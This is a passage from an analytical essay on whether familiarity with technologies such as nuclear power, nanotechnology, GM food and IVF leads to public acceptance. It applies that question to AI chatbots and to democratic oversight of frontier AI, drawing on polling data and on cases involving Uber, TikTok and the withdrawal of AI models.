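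In 2025, within about six weeks, Anthropic gave its existing personal users the same choice about whether to allow their conversations to be used for training. The resulting data are unusually useful because the company could compare the refusal rates of people who had used Claude for a month and people who had used it for two years. The switch was preset to "on", which would inflate acceptance in both groups, and the people who disliked Anthropic's practices most may have left before the choice appeared. But if long-standing users refused at least as often as newcomers, it would be hard to argue that familiarity had made them comfortable with this use of their conversations.

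## What happened with earlier technologies

The public has had chatbots like ChatGPT only since late 2022, so it is too early to know where opinion about them will settle. Pollsters have asked about older technologies for decades, and public opinion followed a different course for each of the four in this section. Most Americans approved of in vitro fertilisation from the start. Support for nuclear power has fallen and recovered more than once, and genetically modified food remains contested after about thirty years on sale. In an experiment on nanotechnology, reading about it divided people who had held similar views. These cases contradict the common claim that people always get used to new technology.

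### Living near a nuclear plant

Most people who live near American nuclear power plants like them. *Reverse NIMBY* (Bisconti, 2022) reports a survey of 910 people living within 10 miles of a plant. ("NIMBY" stands for "not in my back yard".) Of these, 88% favoured nuclear energy, compared with 77% of a national sample, and 93% were confident that the operating company could run the plant safely. Bisconti attributes this support to familiarity with the plants and their excellent performance.

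The nuclear industry's trade association paid for the survey. Familiarity is only one possible explanation for its results. People who fear nuclear power are less likely to move near a plant and more likely to leave. Neighbours also benefit from the plants. Bisconti excluded plant workers' households, but 92% of the remaining neighbours said the plant provided good local jobs, and two-thirds knew someone who worked there.

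The survey also covered only operating plants, so its plant neighbours don't include people living near Rancho Seco, which voters in Sacramento, California, closed in a 1989 referendum. If the most hostile communities are the most likely to stop or close a plant, those that still have one will look more favourable to nuclear power than the full set of communities where companies tried to build one.

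Some people who live near a nuclear plant don't know it or don't admit it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Proximity (Mis)perception* found that only 54% of adults within 25 miles of a nuclear site said they lived near one, and people who thought such sites risky were less likely to say so. Suppose 100 people live near a plant and 50 of them think it is safe. If 35 of those 50 say they live near it, but only 19 of the other 50 do, a pollster relying on these answers would conclude that 65% of neighbours think the plant is safe. Surveys of AI users could go wrong in the same way if people who dislike AI are less likely to report using it.

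Familiarity may explain part of the neighbours' approval, but it doesn't seem to make them want more nuclear power. Nearly three-quarters of neighbours agreed that the country should build more plants, about the same share as the general public. Although 91% of neighbours had a favourable impression of their own plant, only 78% would accept a new reactor at the same site.

A five-year British study found similar limits. Residents near nuclear plants came to see them as familiar and unremarkable, but their support for new plants was conditional and easily lost, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear seen as 'part of the landscape'*. Electricity Forum's *People near nuke plants don't mind new ones* reports that about a third of residents thought the plants were safe, nearly 40% saw a risk but accepted it, 12% saw no point in worrying, and 16% said the risks far outweighed the benefits. The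 12% sound resigned, but anyone who judged acceptance by the absence of protest would count them with those who felt safe.

### Opinion after nuclear accidents

This acceptance can fall after an accident. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. Huang, Zhou and colleagues surveyed 300 people near the Tianwan nuclear plant in China in 2008 and another 368 within a month of the accident (*Effect of the Fukushima nuclear accident on the risk perception of residents*, 2013). Average acceptance of nuclear power fell from 3.34 to 2.65 on a five-point scale, and the share of people who did not welcome a plant in their own city rose by 41 percentage points.

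After the accident abroad, acceptance fell most among the people who lived closest to the plant. People within 20 km had been slightly more accepting than people 20 to 40 km away, but afterwards they were slightly less so. Huang and colleagues suggest that the nearest residents may have been more accepting at first because of familiarity, self-selection or the wish to believe that their homes were safe.

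This evidence comes from only one plant, and the second survey took place while the accident was still in the news, so acceptance may have recovered later. But if living beside a plant for years had given people good grounds for confidence, we would expect the nearest residents to have been the least shaken.

Bauer, Gylstorff and colleagues collected polls from 1977 to 2016 for *The Fukushima accident and public perceptions about nuclear power around the globe* (2018). Public acceptance of nuclear power fell in the typical country after all three major accidents. It fell least after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, most after the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, and about half as much after Fukushima as after Chernobyl. Acceptance recovered between Chernobyl and Fukushima, helped by the argument that nuclear power could limit climate change, but the trend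 over the whole period was downward.

Bauer and colleagues also found that acceptance fell more after Fukushima in countries where it had been higher beforehand. The correlation was weak (−0.29 across 31 countries) and could be due to chance. Acceptance also had more room to fall in countries where it started higher.

Some people's opinions of nuclear power barely changed after the Fukushima accident. Siegrist and Visschers (2013), in *Acceptance of nuclear power*, surveyed the same 463 Swiss people before the accident, just after it and six months later. Acceptance fell moderately on average, but people's earlier views strongly predicted their later ones. In another Swiss panel, Siegrist, Sütterlin and Keller (2014) found that people who stopped supporting nuclear power had mainly changed their minds about its benefits. If AI is similar, a chatbot's everyday usefulness could protect its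 reputation from bad news better than reassurances about safety would.

In the polls that Bauer and colleagues collected, people who were asked after Fukushima how their opinion had changed reported bigger shifts than successive polls showed. Asking AI users whether a chatbot changed their views could exaggerate its influence in the same way.

### Half a century of American polls

American opinion is the best test of the effects of long familiarity, because the United States has had commercial nuclear power since the 1950s. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who opposed a nuclear plant in their area rose from 45% in 1976 to 60% just after Three Mile Island and 73% just after Chernobyl.

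Much of the first rise in opposition probably came before Three Mile Island, while American reactors were running without a major accident. Resources' *Public opinion and nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island* describes a poll from October 1978, five months before the accident, in which 56% opposed a local plant and 35% did not. When another pollster repeated the question shortly after the accident, the answers had hardly changed.

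Nuclear accidents increased public demand for regulation. In 1976, Gallup found that 40% of Americans wanted to cut back nuclear operations until stricter rules were in place. Just after the Three Mile Island accident, 66% did. The share fell to 55% within about a year, still well above the 1976 level, and returned to 66% after Chernobyl.

Support for nuclear energy as a source of electricity has risen and fallen since then. It was 57% both just before Fukushima and a year later, according to Gallup's *Americans Still Favor Nuclear Power a Year After Fukushima* (2012). By 2016 it had dropped to 44%, which Gallup thought reflected cheap oil and gas more than fear of accidents. By 2025 it had recovered to 61%, according to Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* These swings fit better with changes in how much people think they need nuclear power than with growing familiarity,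 which should have raised support gradually if it were the main influence.

After nearly seventy years of nuclear power, most Americans still oppose having a nuclear plant in their area, though by a much narrower margin than in the early 2000s. Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) found that 53% were opposed and 45% in favour in March 2026.

Distrust of the institutions in charge also did lasting damage to public acceptance of nuclear power. Rosa, in *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, blames public apprehension on past accidents, the industry's misleading assurances about safety, cost and waste, and growing mistrust of the institutions responsible. The plant neighbours Bisconti surveyed, by contrast, trusted their local operator, which suggests that people can trust a company they know while distrusting its industry.

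### Nanotechnology and the familiarity hypothesis

Nanotechnology is the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, for products such as sunscreens and stain-resistant clothing. In the 2000s few Americans had heard much about it, but those who had were more favourable towards it. Some researchers therefore predicted that support would grow as awareness spread, which is known as the familiarity hypothesis. Familiarity here means having heard of a technology, not having used it.

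Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008), in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, tested the hypothesis on about 1,850 Americans. Among people who had heard "some" or "a lot" about nanotechnology, 81% thought its benefits would outweigh its risks, compared with 47% of those who had heard little or nothing. But the people who had heard more were also less worried about mad cow disease, private gun ownership and the internet. Learning about nanotechnology can't have caused that, so people who worry less about risk in general were probably more inclined to read about new technology.

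The researchers then gave about 350 participants two paragraphs, one on nanotechnology's possible benefits and one on its possible risks. The other 1,500 or so read only a short definition. If the familiarity hypothesis were right, the information should have made people more favourable towards nanotechnology, especially those who had known little about it.

Participants also answered questions about their values. In this research, individualists favour free markets and personal initiative, while communitarians put more weight on collective needs. Hierarchists are comfortable with differences in rank and authority, and egalitarians object to them. The table shows average opinion on a four-point scale, where higher scores mean that participants saw the benefits as outweighing the risks.

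| Participants | Definition only | Balanced information |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| Had heard little or nothing before | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| Individualists | 2.62 | 2.73 |
| Communitarians | 2.70 | 2.54 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |

The average opinion did not change, but the opinions of people with different values diverged. Egalitarian communitarians were slightly more favourable than hierarchical individualists without the information, but clearly less favourable with it. The published version, *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), reports no support for the familiarity hypothesis.

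The shifts were small, and the informed group was too small to measure them precisely. Participants also read about nanotechnology for perhaps a minute, which is very different from using a product for months. The experiment is better evidence about selection, because a 34-point gap between people who had and had not heard of nanotechnology did not predict what happened when uninformed people learned more. The Danish panel on ChatGPT showed much the same problem.

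Later experiments suggest that opinions of nanotechnology also depend on who presents the arguments and which uses are emphasised. Kahan and Rejeski (2009), in *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication*, report that people tended to adopt the view of whichever fictional expert seemed to share their values. When experts with different values appeared on both sides, people's opinions converged. Emphasising consumer goods made individualists see more benefit and egalitarians more risk, while emphasising pollution monitoring did the reverse.

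Kahan and Rejeski warned that nanotechnology could become as divisive as nuclear power. It has not, perhaps because most people still rarely think about it. A technology can therefore avoid controversy because few people are paying attention to it, and someone reading polls and sales figures could easily mistake that inattention for approval.

### Genetically modified food

Food made from genetically modified (GM) crops has been on sale in the United States since the mid-1990s. Scientists have altered the genes of these crops so that the plants resist insects or weedkillers. By 2013 most American maize and soya was GM. Yet in a Rutgers University survey that year by William Hallman and colleagues, only 26% of Americans thought they had ever eaten GM food.

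Two decades of eating genetically modified (GM) foods without obvious harm did not settle Americans' opinion of them. In Pew's polls, the share who thought GM foods were worse for health than other foods rose from 39% in 2016 to 49% in 2018. This is weak evidence about hands-on use, because most people didn't know they were eating GM foods. But it shows that a technology can become part of daily life without the public coming to approve of it.

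Attempts to change people's minds with information have had mixed results. In *The Biotechnology Communication Paradox* (2003), Joachim Scholderer and Lynn Frewer gave people in Denmark, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom different kinds of information about GM food. The information didn't improve their attitudes, and every kind made them less likely to choose GM products than a control group was. Longer teaching may work better. In *Modifying Attitudes About Modified Foods* (2019), Jonathon McPhetres and colleagues taught students the underlying science over five weeks, after which they viewed GM food more favourably. A company's leaflet is probably more like the first experiment than the second.

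Labels may also reassure people. Vermont required them on GM food from July 1, 2016, but a federal law replaced the requirement after 27 days, according to IFT's *Labeling may decrease opposition to genetically engineered food*. The economists Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk used data on more than 7,800 people to compare attitudes in Vermont with national attitudes before and after labeling began. The University of Vermont's *Mandatory labels reduce GMO food fears* reports that opposition fell in Vermont but kept rising nationally. This result was contrary to Lusk's earlier worry that labels would act as a warning.

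The comparison is imperfect because the Vermont and national surveys asked different questions, as Purdue University's *Labeling decreases opposition to genetically engineered food* (2018) acknowledges, and because something else in Vermont could have changed opinion there. A food industry survey from the same month as the study found instead that the federal government's proposed label increased concern, according to Quality Assurance Magazine's *New study shows GE labeling reduces consumer opposition*. The industry survey tested a proposed design, while Vermonters saw labels on food in real shops, where price may have mattered more than the labels.

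If Vermont's labels did lower opposition, a likely reason is that they gave shoppers control by letting them identify and avoid GM food. Control had a similar effect in the algorithm experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues. A rule requiring openness can therefore make people more comfortable with a product, so developers can't assume that regulation will reduce public acceptance.

### In vitro fertilisation

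In vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, is a common example of a technology that shocked people before they got used to it. *Scared of CRISPR*, an article in The Conversation about a gene-editing method, uses the history of IVF to argue that fears of medical technology can fade.

IVF shocked some religious leaders and commentators, but not most Americans. In August 1978, days after the birth of Louise Brown, the first baby conceived through IVF, Gallup found that 60% of Americans favoured the procedure and 28% opposed it. Kiefer reports in *The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization* that 53% said they would use it themselves if they could not otherwise have a child. The question may have encouraged approval by describing IVF as a way for infertile couples to have children, but it also mentioned the objection that IVF was "not natural".

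Approval later rose in Australia, from 77% in 1981 to 86% in 2001, according to *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology*, and support for public funding rose from 70% to 79%. Some of this could have happened without anyone changing their mind. If 30% of adults were replaced over those twenty years, and 90% of the newcomers approved compared with 60% of the people they replaced, approval would rise by 9 points.

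Personal use can't explain most of the approval either, because few people have had IVF. A healthy baby is a benefit anyone can understand, and people who object can decline treatment. Supporters also worked to win over the public. Dow's *Looking into the test tube* describes a British television documentary, broadcast when Brown was six weeks old, whose producer wanted to convince viewers that IVF was morally acceptable.

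Governments regulated IVF despite public approval. The Australian state of Victoria passed a law on IVF in 1984. In 1990 the British Parliament required clinics to obtain a licence and banned researchers from keeping embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days. The United States regulated clinics more lightly but withheld federal money from research on embryos. In American and Australian polls, a majority approved of IVF before these laws, so regulation did not create that approval, though strict rules may have helped to preserve it in Britain.

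People can also accept IVF without accepting everything that clinics do. In a 2024 Gallup poll, 82% of Americans considered IVF morally acceptable, but only 49% said the same of destroying frozen embryos, which IVF often involves. Asking only about IVF would have missed that disagreement, just as asking only about AI can miss disagreement about how developers behave.

### How the cases compare with AI chatbots

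| Question | Nuclear power | Nanotechnology | GM food | IVF | AI chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who had hands-on use? | Plant workers; others used the electricity | Buyers of some goods, often unaware | Few people knowingly, though most Americans ate it | Patients | About half of American adults |
| Who bore the risk? | Workers, neighbours and people downwind | Workers, buyers and the environment | Consumers and the environment | Patients and their children | Users for everyday errors; everyone for the most capable models |
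| How visible was the benefit? | Low, except for local jobs | Low | Low for shoppers, higher for farmers | Very high | High for regular users |
| Could people refuse? | Only by moving or through politics | Rarely, without labels | With difficulty, without labels | Yes | They can refuse the product but not its wider risks |
| Did acceptance extend to the makers? | To local operators, but not to the industry | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Not so far |
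| Did it extend to lighter rules? | No | No sign of it | No; many people wanted labels | No | Mostly not |

As with IVF, the most appealing features of AI chatbots are that people choose to use them and can see the benefit. The risks of frontier AI development are more like those of nuclear power, because they fall on people who did not choose them. Chatbots could therefore be popular even if the industry that makes them is not, a pattern already visible in the national surveys.

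### Do people always get used to new technology?

IVF fits the claim best, although most people approved of it from the start, so the public had less to get used to. Nuclear power partly fits, because many people who live near plants are comfortable with them and local opposition in the US has weakened since the early 2000s. But that opposition also grew during years without a major accident, which is the opposite of what the claim predicts. GM food contradicts the claim, at least over its first few decades. The nanotechnology experiment contradicts the narrower claim that people become more favourable as they learn more.

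The claim can be tested only if it comes with a deadline. If its defenders reply that the public will accept GM food eventually, no evidence could prove them wrong, and the claim would be of little use to anyone deciding what to do about AI in the next few years.

The claim seems convincing partly because of survivorship bias, the mistake of drawing conclusions only from the cases that lasted. People who make the claim tend to mention trains, electricity and cars, which are still everywhere. They rarely mention the X-ray machines that shoe shops used until the 1950s to check how shoes fitted. Customers were familiar with them and many children loved them, but governments banned the machines because of the radiation. Leaded petrol and asbestos were also familiar for decades before governments restricted them.

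The bias can be large. Suppose 100 technologies caused public controversy and people eventually accepted 50 of them. If 45 of the accepted ones and 5 of the rejected ones are still in common use, someone who looks only at technologies in use will find that people accepted 45 out of 50, or 90%, when the true rate was 50%.

Successful technologies also changed as people got used to them. Cars gained seat belts and drivers had to pass tests, so the driving that people accept today is different from the driving of 1910. Where objections led to safer products or stricter rules, later acceptance is evidence that the objections worked, not that they were unnecessary.

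Selective memory can distort the history even of technologies that survived. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Happy Birthday Louise* says that people who want the public to accept cloning and "designer babies" have rewritten the history of IVF, and that the world greeted the first IVF birth with joy. The centre campaigns on these issues, so it has an interest in the story, but Gallup's figures from 1978 support its account. If people remember more early opposition than there was, they will overestimate how much opposition can fade.

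The four cases here can't show how often people come to accept new technology, because they are too few and weren't chosen at random. They can only disprove the claim that people always come to accept it.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The biggest difference is that AI products keep changing after people get used to them. A reactor may run for decades with much the same design, and a patient agrees to each new round of IVF. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, it could only exchange text. By late 2026, OpenAI's agents ran on GPT-6 Astra and were much more powerful than the product someone had become comfortable with in 2023.

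Companies that want to build a second reactor usually need permission, and neighbours get a chance to object. The neighbours Bisconti studied distinguished between the reactor they knew and a new one, even though the site would be the same. AI users have less reason to make this distinction, because a company can change the model while keeping the product's name and interface. Ines, the invented baker, might give today's chatbot access to her email because last year's was reliable, without noticing that the model has changed.

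If people trust a product's name rather than the model behind it, acceptance could keep growing even when each new model has almost no track record. A developer could test this when it releases a new model by telling a random half of its users that a different model now runs the product and inviting both halves to review their permissions. If the informed half withdrew more permissions, the other half was probably relying on experience with the old model.

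AI polls are also harder to interpret because the technology keeps changing. "Nuclear power" meant roughly the same thing to Americans in 1986 as in 2026, but ChatGPT had not been released when Pew asked about "AI" in 2021. Concern could stay flat because people grew more tolerant of any given AI system while the systems became more worrying. Researchers could separate these two effects by asking about the same descriptions every year, such as an AI that drafts emails and one that sends them without approval.

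The earlier cases also involved little hands-on use. People who choose to use chatbots every day may form stronger attachments to the technology than people who lived near a reactor or unknowingly ate GM food. Driverless cars are a closer comparison, but far fewer people have used them.

Finally, people may find it harder to dismiss an AI accident in another country than a nuclear one. GlobeScan's *Opposition to Nuclear Energy Grows* (2011) found that opposition to new plants had increased in most of the countries it had tracked since 2005, but that Fukushima had little effect on opinion in the United Kingdom and the United States. Huang and colleagues cite a similar pattern after Chernobyl, when American opposition hardly rose, possibly because Americans thought an accident at a Soviet reactor had no bearing on their own reactors. People in many countries use the same few AI models, so a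 serious accident involving one could change opinion in all of those countries at once, including among users who had never had a problem.

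## What familiarity means for democratic oversight of frontier AI

Using AI could weaken oversight of frontier development, but only if it makes people oppose strict rules, those people act on their views, and officials give way. So far the evidence for each step is partial. The heaviest users want as much government involvement as everyone else, though they are less willing to slow AI down. Companies such as Uber have turned customers into a political force, but they have also lost to governments they once defeated. American officials became more supportive of AI regulation after ChatGPT appeared.

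### Do users want developers left alone?

Earlier sections showed that users support regulation almost as much as non-users do. The largest survey on the subject had similar results, with one exception. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 and identified "integrated users", the 6% who used AI every day both at work and in their personal lives. Of these, 74% wanted the government involved in the development and regulation of AI, compared with 71% of the whole sample. Their preferences in eight policy areas were also nearly the same as the public's.

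The exception is that integrated users were "markedly less inclined" to say that AI development should be slowed or stopped. This matters for frontier development because a slowdown would mostly affect models nobody has used yet. Dreksler and colleagues similarly found in earlier work that people who used generative AI more were less supportive of banning AI that could feel and perceive.

Selection could explain much of this. Nearly two-thirds of integrated users said they take up new technology early, compared with 30% of the public, so many of them may have welcomed fast progress before they used a chatbot. Anthropic also has an interest in how the public sees AI, though it published some unflattering results, including that few Americans trust AI companies.

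Demand for rules has stayed high as use has grown. *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025), a report by the AI governance organisation Fathom, found that more than 75% of Americans supported guardrails on matters such as privacy, cyberattacks and human oversight. Over the previous year, the share who were excited about AI had risen from 32% to 36%, and the share who were concerned from 30% to 33%. The share who felt both equally had fallen from 34% to 27%, so some people with mixed feelings seem to have become mainly excited and others mainly concerned.

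A government that required outside testing of frontier models would therefore face little opposition from users, but one that tried to halt the training of new models might face more.

### How companies draw power from their customers

Political scientists have usually attributed the influence of business to lobbying and donations, or to politicians' worry that companies will invest elsewhere. In *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, Culpepper and Thelen (2020) describe another source, which they call platform power. Platforms are companies, such as Amazon, Uber and Google, through which large numbers of people get goods, services or information. Because people rely on these companies every day, politicians hesitate to pass rules that might make the service worse, even if nobody has lobbied them.

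Platform power needs both dependence and affection. Culpepper and Thelen point out that people love Lego but can manage without it. U.S. Steel was a company the economy depended on but nobody loved. A platform that people both depend on and love has millions of voters on its side.

Culpepper and Thelen expect customers to withdraw their support, though, when an issue sets their interests against the company's, or when they start to think about it as citizens instead of consumers. In the United States, Uber presented its disputes with cities as a fight for choice against taxi monopolies, and it mostly won. In Denmark, taxi companies and unions made the dispute about whether Uber's drivers paid the taxes that fund the welfare state. The largest union released comic videos on that theme, which drew more than 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people, and Uber lost.

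Culpepper and Thelen chose these cases to illustrate their theory and acknowledge that platforms were too new for a systematic test. Their best experimental support comes from research on trade in Japan, where prompting people to think as consumers raised support for free trade by up to 9%.

Do AI companies have this kind of power? Anthropic's survey gives a rough measure of dependence. It asked people how much disruption they would feel if AI became unavailable tomorrow. Of the 56% who worried about becoming dependent on AI, about a fifth expected significant disruption, and of the other 44%, about a third did. Together that makes

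0.56 × 0.20 + 0.44 × 0.33 ≈ 0.26,

or about one American in four. This is a large group, but most people in late 2025 thought they could lose AI without much trouble.

The public seems to like AI companies less than it liked technology companies in the past. Culpepper and Thelen cite an international survey from 2018 in which 74% of people trusted technology companies to do what is right. In July 2026, Navigator Research found that only 23% of people in closely contested congressional districts viewed AI companies favourably, while 65% viewed them unfavourably. The questions and samples differ too much for a direct comparison. But Culpepper and Thelen expect companies that lose the public's trust to lose regulatory fights too, even if they keep their customers.

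Chatbot users can also switch to a rival in minutes. A rule that affected one developer would barely inconvenience them, so they would have less reason to defend that company than Uber riders had in a city with few alternatives. If a rule applied to all frontier developers, users couldn't avoid it by switching, but they could keep using the products they already had if it covered only new models.

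### Uber's riders in New York

Uber's best-known attempt to enlist its customers in a political fight came in July 2015, when New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, and the city council proposed a one-year cap on the growth of its fleet. Uber had 2 million members in the city and was gaining 25,000 a week, according to WNYC's *To Fight City Hall, Uber Plays to Race* (2015). Uber added a "De Blasio's Uber" view to its app, which showed the long waits it said the cap would cause. The Washington Times (2015) reported that the app also asked riders to email the mayor and the council.

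The city dropped the cap in return for Uber's participation in a traffic study. *Here's what happens when a politician fights Uber* (Groden, 2015) reports that voter disapproval of de Blasio rose from 40% in May to 44% by early August, and that one of the mayor's aides attributed much of the rise to Uber's campaign.

The riders' contribution is hard to determine. Sampling error alone could produce a four-point change, and de Blasio's approval rating stayed at 44%. Uber also bought television advertisements. WNYC reported that some of the same consultants had worked on a television campaign for charter schools the year before, and that de Blasio had backed down then too. That campaign had no app or riders. *Disrupting Democracy* (2016), a report by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, likewise argues that Uber's gains came from turning money into political influence.

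Riders' influence also depended on Uber. *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption* (Collier, Dubal and Carter, 2018) describes customers and drivers as having no power of their own in these disputes and relying on others to represent them. Uber often mobilised them to lobby cities and states for outcomes that suited it. A rider who wanted both plenty of cars and better pay for drivers had no way to say so through these campaigns.

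Three years later, the council voted 39 to 6 to freeze new ride-hailing licences for a year, and also voted to set minimum pay for drivers. Fleishman (2018) reports in *New York Freezes Ride-Sharing Vehicles, Orders Minimum Wage for Uber, Lyft Drivers* that about 80,000 vehicles were by then providing 17 million rides a month. The debate had moved to congestion, drivers' incomes and the recent suicides of six drivers. Bloomberg News' *New York approves first U.S. cap on Uber, app-based cab drivers* (2018) described the vote as a sign that politicians had changed their attitude to ride-hailing companies.

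New York City failed to pass a cap on ride-hailing vehicles in 2015 but passed one in 2018, when more New Yorkers relied on the apps. This fits better with Culpepper and Thelen's view that people withdraw their support from a company when they start to judge it as citizens rather than consumers than with the idea that growing use steadily weakens oversight.

### TikTok's users and a ban

Users may respond differently when a law would take a product away, as in the American debate over banning the video app TikTok. Pew Research Center's *Fewer Americans now support TikTok ban* (2025) found that 12% of TikTok users supported a ban in early 2025, compared with 45% of non-users. This 33-point gap is about four times as wide as the gap between heavy AI users and non-users on whether the government had done too little to regulate AI. The self-interest theory predicts a wider gap over a ban, since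 most rules leave the product available.

Among people who opposed a TikTok ban, users and non-users of the app were about equally likely to call free speech a major reason (74% and 75%). But 76% of users gave TikTok's information and entertainment as a major reason, compared with 37% of non-users.

Use explains the trend in national opinion less well. Pew Research Center (2025) found that support for a ban fell from 50% in March 2023 to 34% two years later. Support fell among non-users as well as users, so something other than hands-on use must have changed people's minds.

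TikTok also tried Uber's tactic. In March 2024 it sent users an alert urging them to phone Congress, and they flooded the offices with calls. A week later the House passed the bill anyway, by 352 votes to 65. Some members said the calls had only confirmed their worries about the company's influence.

In January 2026 TikTok agreed to move its US operations into a new venture backed largely by non-Chinese investors, according to Pew Research Center. The government had changed who controlled the company, but users kept the app. Much oversight of frontier AI could work similarly, because rules on security or testing need not change the chatbot that people already use.

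### Users' reactions when AI products disappear

People have abruptly lost an AI product in three notable cases, twice because a government acted and once because the developer did.

On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. Matteo Salvini, a deputy prime minister, called the order disproportionate. The authority allowed ChatGPT to return four weeks later, after OpenAI had given users more information and a way to object to training on their data.

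Many Italians worked around the block on ChatGPT. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those elsewhere in Europe and found that Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. Use of tools for evading internet restrictions rose. These findings show that some people already depended on ChatGPT, but someone who can evade a ban has less reason to campaign against it. The ban also came from an independent regulator, and Culpepper and Thelen expect regulators to respond less to customers than elected politicians do.

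The most determined campaign by AI users targeted a developer. OpenAI removed its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but paying customers complained and it restored the model within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had needed more time to adapt, and announced that it would retire the model on February 13.

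Users protested again. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that a petition to keep GPT-4o had more than 13,000 signatures, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, described people making their own substitutes. In its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), the #keep4o movement accused OpenAI of a "calculated breach of trust".

By then, only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o. Based on the 800 million weekly ChatGPT users OpenAI reported in late 2025, that would be about 800,000 people, some sixty times the number who had signed. A small, intense group had delayed the model's retirement by six months but could not prevent it.

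The campaign is poor evidence that attachment makes people accept what developers do. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts and found signs of an emotional bond with the model in 27%. Others objected to losing control, and one user called choosing a model "a basic right that you took away". *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) classified about 10% of a much larger collection of posts as being about user rights and AI governance, including limits on a company's power to change its models. These people were so attached to the product that they wanted its developer to have less freedom. The same attachment could lead users to resist a regulator's order to withdraw a harmful model.

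In June 2026 a government forced the withdrawal of two frontier models. On June 12 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most advanced models. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Anthropic disabled both for every customer. A US official confirmed the department's letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government later lifted the controls, and access began to return on July 1, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

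Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to the recall of "a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over what the company considered a narrow way around its safeguards. The objection rested partly on how many people used the model. Anthropic also argued that other public models could find the same software flaws, and that the government's standard would halt almost all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process.

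A large number of users can be an argument both for and against recalling an AI product. A recall disrupts more people when the product is popular, but more people can also misuse it if its safeguards fail.

No published poll appears to have asked Americans about the June order. The closest is a February poll about an earlier dispute, in which Anthropic refused to give the military unrestricted access to its AI. In that poll, 47% of adults called penalising Anthropic government overreach and 29% considered it necessary for national security, according to *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) from the technology policy think tank ITIF. In a poll for the campaign group Demand Progress, 66% of voters said the government should not be able to force AI companies to provide unrestricted access for analysing citizens' personal data.

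Neither result shows that the public would have sided with Anthropic in June. In February the company defended limits on how the government could use AI, and in June it defended the release of a powerful model. Someone who wanted caution in both cases could have supported the company in February and the government in June.

### What officials hear and what they do

Using AI products could weaken oversight even if most users support oversight, because officials notice the people who contact them. Suppose a politician represents 100,000 adults. Of these, 65,000 want stricter rules for AI developers, but only one in 200 of them writes to say so, which makes 325 letters. Another 8,000 oppose the rules, and a button in an app prompts one in ten of them to send a letter, which a chatbot could draft. That makes 800 letters, so about 71% of the letters oppose rules that most constituents want.

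Companies can also influence what officials believe about public opinion. Culpepper and Thelen cite research by Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes, who found that corporate interests particularly influence how congressional staff estimate opinion in their districts.

Yet local American officials became more supportive of AI regulation as chatbots spread. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of about 500 elected local officials in spring 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and about 500 a year later.

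| View of local officials | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI should be regulated (all) | 56% | 74% |
| AI should be regulated (Republicans) | 43% | 68% |
| AI should be regulated (Democrats) | 75% | 84% |
| AI's overall impact up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI's overall impact up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

The 18-point rise in support for regulation is far too large to be sampling error. Hatz and colleagues can't rule out causes other than ChatGPT, and their main results don't separate officials who had used it from those who had only read about it. The survey also ended before most Americans had tried a chatbot, so pressure from satisfied users might have grown since. Still, the rise is evidence against the idea that the arrival of a popular product immediately makes officials more lenient.

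Voters are also suspicious of the industry's political role. In April 2026, Navigator Research asked Americans to choose up to three industries with too much influence over US politics. Tech and AI companies were chosen by 34%, and oil and gas companies, the most common answer, by 40%. The share who think tech and AI companies have too much influence is probably higher than 34%, because respondents could choose only three industries. In battleground districts, 65% agreed that the heads of AI companies belong to a "corrupt elite" that manipulates politics. That statement combined several accusations, and Navigator is a progressive project, so the figure may overstate how many people hold the full view. Navigator concluded that Americans want lawmakers to rein in AI but trust neither party to do it.

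These attitudes will affect policy only if people vote or campaign on them. So far the most active opposition has been to data centres. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that by summer 2026, 44% of Americans strongly opposed building one in their area, although views on AI regulation had barely changed since spring. People may more readily think as citizens about a data centre near their home than about an AI model, which they will never see.

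Officials may also have priorities that have little to do with users. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a poll in which guardrails had more support than American leadership over China in technology, and contrasts this with how people in power have approached the AI race. A coalition of creative organisations that campaigns on AI paid for the poll. If leaders loosen oversight because they fear losing to China, researchers who looked only at use and policy could wrongly attribute the change to satisfied users.

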